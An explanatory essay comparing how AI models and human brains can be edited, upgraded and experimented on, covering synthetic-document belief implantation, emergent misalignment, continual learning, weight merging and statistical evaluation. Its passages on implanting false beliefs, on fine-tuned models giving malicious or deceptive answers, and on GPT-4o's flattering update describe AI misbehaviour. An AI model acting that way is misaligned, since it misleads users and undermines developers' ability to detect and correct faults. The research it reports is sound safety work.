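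### Implanting a belief with documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edits reach that far. Under its definition, a model "believes" an implanted claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does ordinary knowledge.

Researchers compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, 24 false facts: a persuasive prompt, a direct editing method called AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the claim were true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

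Models trained on the documents applied the false temperature when asked to program a smart oven. The claims also affected rough estimates that depended on them only indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models also applied the claims well, but often gave up a claim when a second model argued against it for four rounds. The models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim, and some cited supporting details from the invented world. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and models edited with it often reflected one consequence of a claim but not the others.

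Document training did not reliably implant claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Even where behaviour changed completely, a simple classifier applied to a smaller model's activations could usually distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The exceptions were the most plausible falsehoods, mainly claims about recent events.

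Later work has looked for more efficient or flexible versions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model to treat any facts in a tagged part of the prompt as true, so that a user could change them without retraining. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandons the facts more readily when repeatedly challenged than a model trained on documents about a single fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through stories and multi-step questions. After five batches of edits, the model had forgotten only a modest amount from the earlier batches, and its score on a general knowledge exam had not fallen.

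These results count against the idea that write access makes software easy to improve. Direct editing relies on an explicit account of where the network stores its facts, yet it produces a shallower change than document training does. Document training is a form of teaching, and it doesn't require knowing which weights to change.

### When a narrow change spreads

Training a model to change one behavior can also change unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

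Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

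Wang and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many directions, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. One direction, active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad code strengthens a villainous one because this makes bad code more likely and so reduces the training error. The stronger character would then affect the model's answers on other subjects too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions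 in four open models. Steering an aligned model along just one of them made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

How often this happens is disputed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study's rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect appeared late in training, and stopping earlier avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the intended skill, although one run kept only 75%.

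*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training sets, using about 3,200 questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour. Its score is the rise in the percentage of bad answers divided by the largest rise possible. A model that goes from 20% bad answers to 60% rises by 40 of a possible 80 points, so it scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest averages, which may be good news, but the training may simply have had less power to change Qwen3.8-27B, because its unusual design meant that LoRA reached the attention weights of only 16 of its 64 layers. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

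How far a change spreads beyond the training examples depends on the model, what it is being taught and how long the training lasts. Developers can therefore often avoid this spread, but they can't assume that training on a narrow set of examples will change only the behavior those examples cover.

### What people can do to a living brain

The ways of changing a living brain have rough counterparts among the ways of changing a model. Drugs are the least precise way to change a brain, because they travel in the blood and act wherever there are matching receptors. Drugs that mimic dopamine can ease the stiffness of Parkinson's disease, but in some patients they also cause compulsive gambling, a side effect somewhat like emergent misalignment.

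Electrical stimulation is more local. Surgeons can place electrodes in a chosen structure deep in the brain, and doctors then adjust the current by trial and error and can turn it off. The current affects all the cells within a few millimetres, whatever they are doing. Some implants, such as artificial cochleas, send signals to the nervous system, and others read signals from the motor cortex to let paralysed people move a cursor. Neither kind rewrites what a person knows. Gene therapy can supply a missing enzyme to brain cells, but genes don't store the facts a person has learned, and doctors can't easily remove a new gene.

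The nearest thing to ROME in a living brain is a 2013 experiment by Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at MIT. They labelled the cells in a mouse's hippocampus that were active while it explored one box. Later they switched those cells on with light while giving the mouse a shock in a different box. The mouse then froze when it was put back in the first box, although it had never been shocked there. The experiment edited a memory, but it required genetically altered animals and an optical fibre in the brain, and it could only tie an existing memory to fear.

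For most purposes, the best way to change a human brain is practice or instruction, and instruction works remarkably well by the standards that Slocum and colleagues apply to models. Someone who hears from a trusted friend that workers have moved the Space Needle to Paris will immediately know that it is missing from Seattle's skyline. They won't need to be taught separately that Paris now has the Space Needle, and learning the fact probably won't make their character worse. Brains are at their greatest disadvantage with large changes to skill, which take years, and with changes that require setting particular connections, which nobody can do in a human being.

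### Adding neurons to an emulated brain

In Bostrom's example, which AI Impacts quotes, a researcher adds neurons to an emulated brain or makes them more excitable without surgery. Sotala suggests that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering.

Adding the neurons would be easier than connecting them usefully. A neuron with no connections does nothing, and one with random connections adds noise. A real cortical neuron has thousands of connections, and no one knows which wiring would make an emulated person better at algebra. The researcher would probably copy the area's general wiring pattern and let the emulation learn to use the extra cells. That requires an emulation accurate enough to learn as a brain does, and then perhaps months or years of simulated practice. Excitability is simpler to change, since it might be a single setting for a whole type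 of cell. But brains depend on a balance between excitation and inhibition, and too much excitation can cause a seizure.

The experiment can be done more cleanly in an artificial network, where a developer can add units to a layer, set their outgoing weights to zero so that the output is unchanged, and then train the network to use them. The extra capacity helps only if the rest of the network uses it properly. Some editing methods similarly put new facts in added memory and leave the original weights alone. Yang and colleagues tested two of these, GRACE and WISE, on Llama-2-7b-chat. Both scored above 98% under the older scoring method, but when the model had to answer normally they scored 1.2% and 21.6% respectively, mainly because it gave the right answer and then went on to make false statements.

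So a researcher could easily try such changes, as Bostrom claims, but finding one that helped might take a long series of trials.

### Entanglement, and undoing a bad edit

A sceptic might say that software minds will be nearly as hard to edit precisely as brains, because networks don't store each piece of knowledge separately. The mathematics of ROME partly supports this. A key in GPT-2 XL is a list of 6,400 numbers, so at most 6,400 keys can have no overlap with one another, and the model has learned far more facts than that. Most edits must therefore disturb something else slightly, and thousands of these disturbances can add up to the collapse that Yang and colleagues observed.

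Emergent misalignment suggests that the same is true of behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training shifted a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They also tried other learning schedules, hoping that one would teach the narrow task equally well without the broad effect, and found none that clearly did. (Stopping early, as Schreiber and Goldstein recommend, gives up a little of the task.)

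Precise edits to a trained system are generally hard, but not nearly as hard as precise edits to a brain. A single factual edit with ROME lowered accuracy on related facts by less than three percentage points, and nobody can make even a clumsy edit of that kind in a person. Entanglement between behaviours can also be useful. One direction in the activations controls many kinds of bad behaviour, so a developer can reduce them all by subtracting it.

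Developers can undo a failed edit to a model, which is a real difference from brains. They can restore a saved copy of the old weights, subtract the update *BA* from the edited weights *W* + *BA*, or stop adding a steering vector. Each of these returns the model to exactly what it was before. The search through many modified copies that Sotala describes also relies on being able to discard bad results.

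The freedom to edit a trained system helps only if tests detect the damage an edit causes. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on wrong answers to mathematics problems had a misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31. Looking inside the network may reveal damage that such tests miss. Wang and colleagues tracked a direction in the network's internal activity that they associated with villains. Activity in that direction increased when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests.

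Repairing a changed model may not undo the change as fully as restoring its old weights. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of good code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining on good health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so the training may have hidden part of the fault without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar cases, including three common remedies that made the bad behaviour rarer, although certain prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered it. Steering can also fall short. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a model towards honesty reduced its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%, but the rate had been zero before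 the bad training.

A mind that edited itself might not want to undo the edit. Sotala gives the example of an upload that removes its distress at its friends' deaths by making itself believe they are still alive, and then sees nothing to fix. Developers hold the files for today's models, so the more ordinary problem is delay. If they find a fault a year after an edit, they can still restore the old file, but they lose everything the model has learned since.

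## Adding new knowledge without losing the old

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so a developer who restores a year-old file loses only the training done since then.

A system is upgradable if it can gain new abilities and keep them without losing old ones. People do this well. Someone who learns Portuguese at forty can still drive a car, and will still know some Portuguese a year later. A system can fail by losing old abilities or by not retaining the new ones.

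### Replacement, fine-tuning and learning during use

When a company announces an upgrade, it has often replaced the old model with one trained from scratch. The new model may work well, but it retains nothing directly from the old one. It can do what the old model did because it learned those things again, from much the same text, in another training run.

Fine-tuning the old model costs far less than a new training run, but it risks damaging the model's existing abilities. Narrow training has also given some models a bad character, and fine-tuning can go wrong in other ways.

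People constantly learn as they work. An accountant who discovers in March that a supplier always invoices late will allow for it in April, without a separate training session. Researchers call this continual learning if it lasts.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models in use as "largely static". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also finds no leading model that learns during use by changing its weights.

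### How a network forgets

A network with two weights is enough to show the main difficulty. It multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results. Task A is to output 1 for inputs (1, 0), and task B is to output 3 for inputs (1, 1). Both weights start at zero.

Training on A raises *w*₁ to 1 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now outputs 1 on task B, which is 2 too low. Training on B raises both weights equally, since both inputs are 1, until they reach (2, 1). The network now gets B right, but its output on A has gone from 1 to 2. The examples for B contained no information about A, so training on them did not keep *w*₁ at 1.

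Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, 2) solve both. Training that alternates between A and B approaches those weights, halving the error on A in each round. Developers do the same on a large scale by mixing old examples with new ones, which they call replay. However, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model needs more replay as it gains experience, and that today's models go through many rounds of training, each with something to preserve.

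Another remedy protects the weights that old tasks depend on. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty to the error on task B:

*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after task A, *F*ᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, A depends only on *w*₁, so *F*₂ is zero. Training on B can then move *w*₂ freely and ends at (1, 2).

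Now suppose task C is to output 5 when the inputs are (0, 1). No pair of weights solves all three tasks, so a network that fully protects A and B can't learn C. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma, because keeping weights stable preserves old knowledge but makes it harder to learn anything new. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats forgetting as a natural result of fitting experience into a network with limited capacity. That explanation fits task C, but it fits the loss of task A less well, because that loss was avoidable. Much of the forgetting in language models is probably avoidable too, since developers who train on everything together do get a model with all the abilities.

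### Training that forgets less

Some ways of fine-tuning damage a model's older abilities much less than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produced its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones. Both methods raised scores on the new task to similar levels. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

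Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced the difference in a small network that had to tell even digits from odd ones. It could answer with any digit of the right kind, so "8" was correct for a picture of a 4. Supervised training trained the network to give particular, arbitrarily chosen labels, which could change its answer from "4" to "8" for no benefit. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct answers the network already tended to give.

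They measured this movement by comparing the model's answers on the new task before and after training, using KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The kind of training mattered only because of how far it moved the model. When the researchers trained the network to imitate the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

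The finding is most useful for skills that a model already partly has. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model sometimes produces, and a model is very unlikely to guess the name of a supplier that opened last week. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which a copy of the model that has seen a demonstration supervises the attempts of a copy that hasn't. Long sequences of tasks are another difficulty. The same review cites evidence that reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting when a model learns several image tasks in a row, but Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, consider it an open question whether this holds for harder sequences that keep introducing new categories or new types of picture.

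To add new facts, Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a small language model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When new text arrives, their software finds the slots that this text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses, then trains only those. It leaves the commonly used slots unchanged because they may help with grammar. After the model had learned 1,000 trivia facts by training 500 slots at a time, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

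That model had 1.3 billion weights and included memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that developers have already trained. It also finds little forgetting, although the balance between learning and retention varies with the task.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model writes its own training material about each new passage, and software then fine-tunes the model on it. Scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the changes accumulated, but the model didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) extends this procedure with a gate that tests each change, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down.

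In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had directly rewritten some of its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Upgradability requires gains to accumulate, but every session began from the original weights, so the model never added one gain to another.

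Other researchers want to redesign the network. *Nested Learning* proposes parts that update at different speeds, so that fast ones can absorb new information while slow ones change little. This loosely resembles the brain, where the hippocampus records an experience quickly and the neocortex takes it in gradually. Hope, a model built this way, did better than standard designs on several tests. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its developers didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were enough. He and Vahab Mirrokni have since proposed the "sleep phase" that Google Research announced in October 2026, in which a model integrates new facts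 into its existing knowledge.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that resets units the network barely uses. Its best-known tests, published in 2024, were about plasticity, the ability to keep learning, which networks gradually lose when trained on a very long series of tasks. Preventing that loss wouldn't by itself preserve what a network had learned from earlier tasks.

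Continual learning already works in some narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of data from Bosch factories, where a program that predicts machine failures has to handle new product configurations while older ones stay in production. Across 25 configurations, continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. A general language model is harder to check, because nobody can list everything it should still be able to do, whereas Bosch's engineers can test their program on every configuration. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, include lifelong learning among the abilities that AI research has "rarely explored", and find that the tests companies publish with new models seldom cover such abilities.

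### Memory outside the weights

Most of the memory that companies sold in 2026 was stored in files. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September, shortly after Meta launched Muse. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes both as keeping information between tasks, so users don't have to repeat themselves.

A model can use new information without a change to its weights if the information is in its context, the text it is currently working with. Some models accept one or two million tokens of context. An instance can also write notes for later instances to read, and retrieval software can search a large store of documents and copy relevant passages into the context. In all these cases, deleting the text removes the knowledge.

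*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a well-educated adult on ten abilities. Both models scored zero out of ten on one of these, long-term memory storage. Four of the ten points were for associations, such as applying a user's preference later without a reminder. Three were for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three were for exact recall, such as of an address mentioned earlier in the day.

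GPT-5 received its score of zero even though ChatGPT could already save notes about its users. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and retrieval as "contortions" that use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and can't hold weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a better system might have a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the model as it works.

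Note-taking has improved since then. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process in which a model reviews its past sessions. The Decoder reports that the model can read up to 100 sessions and write a new set of notes without duplicate or outdated entries, while the old set stays intact in case the new one is worse.

Anthropic has tested note-taking on the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players earn badges as they progress. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that after about 10,000 steps, the older model Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files and earned one badge. It once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned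 four badges. Anthropic credits Fable 5's more selective notes, but Fable 5 is also a much stronger model and might have earned more badges even without notes.

A second experiment, which tested the same notes before and after dreaming, is better evidence. Claude had recorded that a building stood at the eastern exit of a cave when it was at the western entrance. Every time Claude left the building, it concluded it had crossed the cave, and it fell off the same ledge three times. The researchers then ran dreaming on the notes. The model compared the notes with the session log, corrected the mistake, and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

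An assistant with good notes should now be able to answer many of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions, such as what is on a grocery list. Their score of zero is therefore out of date as a measure of what a product does, but it still looks about right for the leading models as a measure of lasting change in the model itself.

*When Memories Get Good* argues that the distinction may not matter much, because better notes and longer contexts could make this makeshift continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. That seems right for facts and rules, since a note can easily record that a ledge is one-way. But experienced mechanics who can hear that a bearing is failing would struggle to explain in writing how they can tell. For skills like this, changing the weights probably has an advantage that better notes won't remove.

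Companies also have reasons to keep the weights fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that learning during use could erase a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because the results of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else. Users could also deliberately teach a model bad habits. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* therefore describes updating weights during use as a problem of trust as well as tools, and expects it to happen first in high-volume work with clear feedback.

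### A billion copies synchronised every hour

Developers can do something like the hourly synchronising in Bostrom's list by averaging gradients, merging weights or sharing files.

Identical copies of a model already pool what they learn during training by averaging their gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, the change that would reduce the error. At each step, averaging gives the same result as one copy learning from all the examples, so dividing the examples among copies doesn't change what the model learns.

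Hinton considers the ability of network copies to share what they learn a great advantage over brains. No two brains have the same wiring, so a list of the connection strengths in one would be useless to another, and a teacher has to put knowledge into language. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries around a hundred bits, while copies of a network can exchange changes to billions or trillions of weights. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because most of those changes are tiny and a single sentence can convey something important, such as that a bridge is closed. But copies of a network can also share skills that nobody knows how to put into words, whereas a surgeon can't pass on manual skill to a student through words alone.

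Copies working for customers don't normally produce gradients. Calculating a gradient requires information about what a better output would have been, which an ordinary conversation rarely provides. The copies also need to have the same weights at the start of each calculation.

Merging lets the copies train separately before they are combined. If the copies start with weights θ₀ and copy *i* ends with θ₀ + τᵢ, the simplest merged model has weights θ₀ + Στᵢ, often with the sum scaled down. In the two-weight example, a copy that learns only task A changes its weights by (1, 0), and one that learns only task B changes them by (1.5, 1.5).

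| How the two copies combine | Resulting weights | Output on A (correct: 1) | Output on B (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the separate changes | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Average the separate changes | (1.25, 0.75) | 1.25 | 2 |
| Average the gradients at every step | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Merging fails here because both copies changed *w*₁ and neither change accounted for the other. If the tasks had used different inputs, adding the changes would have worked perfectly. Real networks fall between these two cases. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues added together the changes from eight image-recognition tasks, and the merged model kept about 91% of the accuracy of eight separate specialist models.

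The copies must also descend from the same trained model. If two networks start from different random weights, unit 17 in one may do the job of unit 203 in the other, so averaging their weights would combine values that serve unrelated functions. Matching up the neurons of two brains poses much the same problem.

Merging at intervals can work well when the copies have similar tasks. For years, Google has improved the word predictions of its phone keyboard by training copies on people's phones and combining the results. In a 2023 Google DeepMind experiment, eight copies of a small language model trained separately for hundreds of steps at a time and did as well as copies that synchronised at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Both are real examples of what Bostrom describes, but all the copies were learning to predict text. A billion copies doing different jobs would change the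 weights in many more directions.

Sharing files avoids the conflict between weights. Dreaming already does this on a small scale, since it can draw on the sessions of several agents, according to Tech.co's *Claude Will Soon Be Able to ‘Dream,’ According to Anthropic*. Notes also remain usable when a company replaces its model, whereas changes to the old weights are useless to a new model with different weights. However, a copy has to find and read a note before it can use it, and an error in the note can mislead every copy that reads it.

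The amount of material is a problem for any method. At 50 tokens a second, a billion copies would write 180 trillion tokens an hour, six times the text in a 30-trillion-token training run. No copy could fit more than a tiny fraction of it in its context, and training on all of it would take about three times as much computing power as writing it. The copies would have to select what was worth sharing, and they might not be allowed to share much of that. If one copy handles a company's accounts, for example, the company won't want its rivals' copies to know what is in them.

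Sotala suggests a more modest approach, in which a mind that masters a skill packages it as a module for other minds to use. LoRA adapters are the nearest present equivalent. They are small, and any copy of the same base model can load one and remove it later. But loading ten at once adds ten separate changes to the same weights, which brings back the problem of merging.

### Upgrades that made models worse

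On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company started to withdraw it three days later. The update had done well in the usual tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI later said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have caused the flattery.

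Replacing a model can also take away something people valued. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored higher on most tests, but those tests didn't measure the older model's manner, which many users complained they missed. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

Some apparent losses of knowledge are changes in how a model responds. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through the problem in steps when asked. A better prompt or a little more training might restore such an ability, so a falling score doesn't always mean the network has overwritten old knowledge.

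Developers could roll back GPT-4o quickly because they had saved its earlier weights, but someone first had to notice the fault. If a model changed its own weights every hour, developers would also have to work out which update had caused the fault.

### Why evolution hasn't already improved the brain

The brain, by contrast, takes in new facts all day with little harm to old ones, but people have had very little success in improving how it works. In 2009 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed testing any suggested enhancement by asking why, if it would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way.

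Sometimes there is a good reason why evolution has not already made an improvement to the brain. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was harder to supply when food was scarce, so a drug that made it burn a little more might be worth taking now. Evolution also favoured having descendants, while a person may care more about mathematics. Some improvements may have been out of reach because evolution works in small steps and tends to discard harmful ones, even if they would have led to a better design. If none of these reasons applies, Bostrom and Sandberg would expect the improvement to have a hidden drawback.

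Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig collected examples of such costs in a 2011 article, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* Stimulants that help people with poor attention can make people with good attention perform worse, which suggests that there is a best level and many people are already near it. Larger heads make birth more dangerous. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky remembered almost everything he heard, but so much detail came back to him that he had trouble understanding a simple story.

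Software avoids several of these problems. The birth canal doesn't limit the size of a data centre, and developers can keep a design that works badly for months if they expect it to work better in the end. Software doesn't avoid the conflict between stability and plasticity, which follows from storing many things in shared weights and appears even in a network with two weights. Selective memory seems to matter for machines too, since Sonnet 3.7, with its 413 files about *Pokémon*, had a problem rather like Shereshevsky's.

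## Running experiments on minds

Evolution needs many generations to test a change to the brain. A developer can change a copy of a model and compare it with the original the same day, even without knowing beforehand what the change will do.

### Four things researchers can do to a model

Experimentability means being able to restore the subject to an earlier state, clone it, change only one thing, and record every internal value. Neuroscientists can do each of these only partly.

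A researcher can ask a model a question, delete the conversation and ask again, and the first answer won't influence the second. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) points out that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, and that doctors can't undo a treatment to get another independent measurement. Magnetic pulses through the skull disrupt a patch of cortex only briefly, and cooling silences part of an animal's brain only until it warms up, but the animal may still remember the session. Lesions are permanent. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and for the remaining 55 years of his life Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. Psychologists learned a great deal from him, but they could never test him with the tissue back in place.

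Mice of an inbred strain are the nearest thing to clones because their genes are almost identical, but each mouse still has its own neural connections and history. In 1999 John Crabbe and colleagues gave the same strains the same behavioural tests in three laboratories. They took great care to keep conditions equal, but some results still differed between laboratories.

Molaison's case also shows how hard it is to change only one thing in a brain. Scans taken decades later showed that the surgeon had left part of the hippocampus in place and removed some neighbouring tissue, which made it harder to say which loss caused which symptom. Researchers can now use light to switch on chosen cells, but only in animals, as in the false-memory experiment on mice. In a model, a researcher can set a single activation to zero, leave billions of others alone, and know exactly what caused the effects, even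 though they may spread widely.

The usual scanner for recording human brain activity measures blood flow, which changes over seconds, in small blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes can record individual neurons, but typically only hundreds or thousands of the roughly 70 million in a mouse's brain. A computer running an AI model has to calculate every activation, so it can save them all, but researchers still mostly don't know how to work out what the activations mean.

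### How many subjects an experiment needs

Cloning is most useful when the effect is small. Suppose a drug raises people's test scores by 0.1 standard deviations, which is 1.5 points on an IQ scale. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. If one group takes the drug and a separate group doesn't, the number of people in each group has to be

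*n* = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.960 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. The study needs about 3,140 people in all because scores differ for many reasons besides the drug, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

If the researcher could measure each subject both with and without the drug, most of those differences would cancel out. When the two measurements have correlation ρ, the number of pairs is

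*n* = 2(1 − ρ)(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.1²

With ρ = 0.9, this gives about 157 pairs. Medical researchers do something similar when they give each volunteer the drug and a placebo in turn, but the drug or the practice gained in the first round can affect the second. Their method doesn't work at all for something irreversible, such as a year of schooling.

The experiment needs 157 test questions, each giving a pair of scores, one from the altered model and one from the unaltered model. The sample is made up of questions because copies of a model have the same weights and are therefore all the same subject. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection of questions.

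Miller's version of the formula shows what extra copies can and can't do:

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)²(ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average score between models A and B that the researcher wants to detect. Each σ² is the average variance in one model's score when it answers the same question repeatedly, and each *K* is the number of times that model answers each question. The term ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Running more copies increases *K*, which shrinks the two terms containing σ² but does not change ω².

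Suppose two models take a test of 198 questions. Each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. If each model answers every question once, the test can reliably detect a difference of about 13 percentage points. Ten answers per question lower this to about 7 points, and an unlimited number to about 6. (Miller gives 7.5 points for ten answers because the paper uses 1/9 for ω², although its assumptions give 1/12.) Reliably detecting smaller differences requires more questions.

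A correlation of 0.9 is optimistic for most comparisons. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the variance of the difference is usually about the same as the variance of a single model's score. That implies a correlation of about 0.5, which raises the number of questions needed from 157 to about 785. Scores from two versions of one model are often more strongly correlated, especially if the researcher averages several answers per question. In one example, Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same saved model. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated showed no meaningful difference. Pairing them by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold, and averaging over five successive saved versions raised it to 3.5.

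Developers often waste this advantage. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One possible cause is treating related questions as independent. On one reading test, the standard error tripled when Miller grouped questions about the same passage.

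A developer comparing two training methods has to repeat the training several times with each. Training the same network twice with different random numbers produces two somewhat different models, and one may be better by luck, so questioning one model from each method isn't enough to tell which method works better.

### Automated search for improvements

Because each trial takes few resources, software can also search for improvements by repeatedly proposing a change, testing it and keeping it if it helps. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs this way. Language models rewrite parts of a program, an automatic check scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker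 Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also made a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

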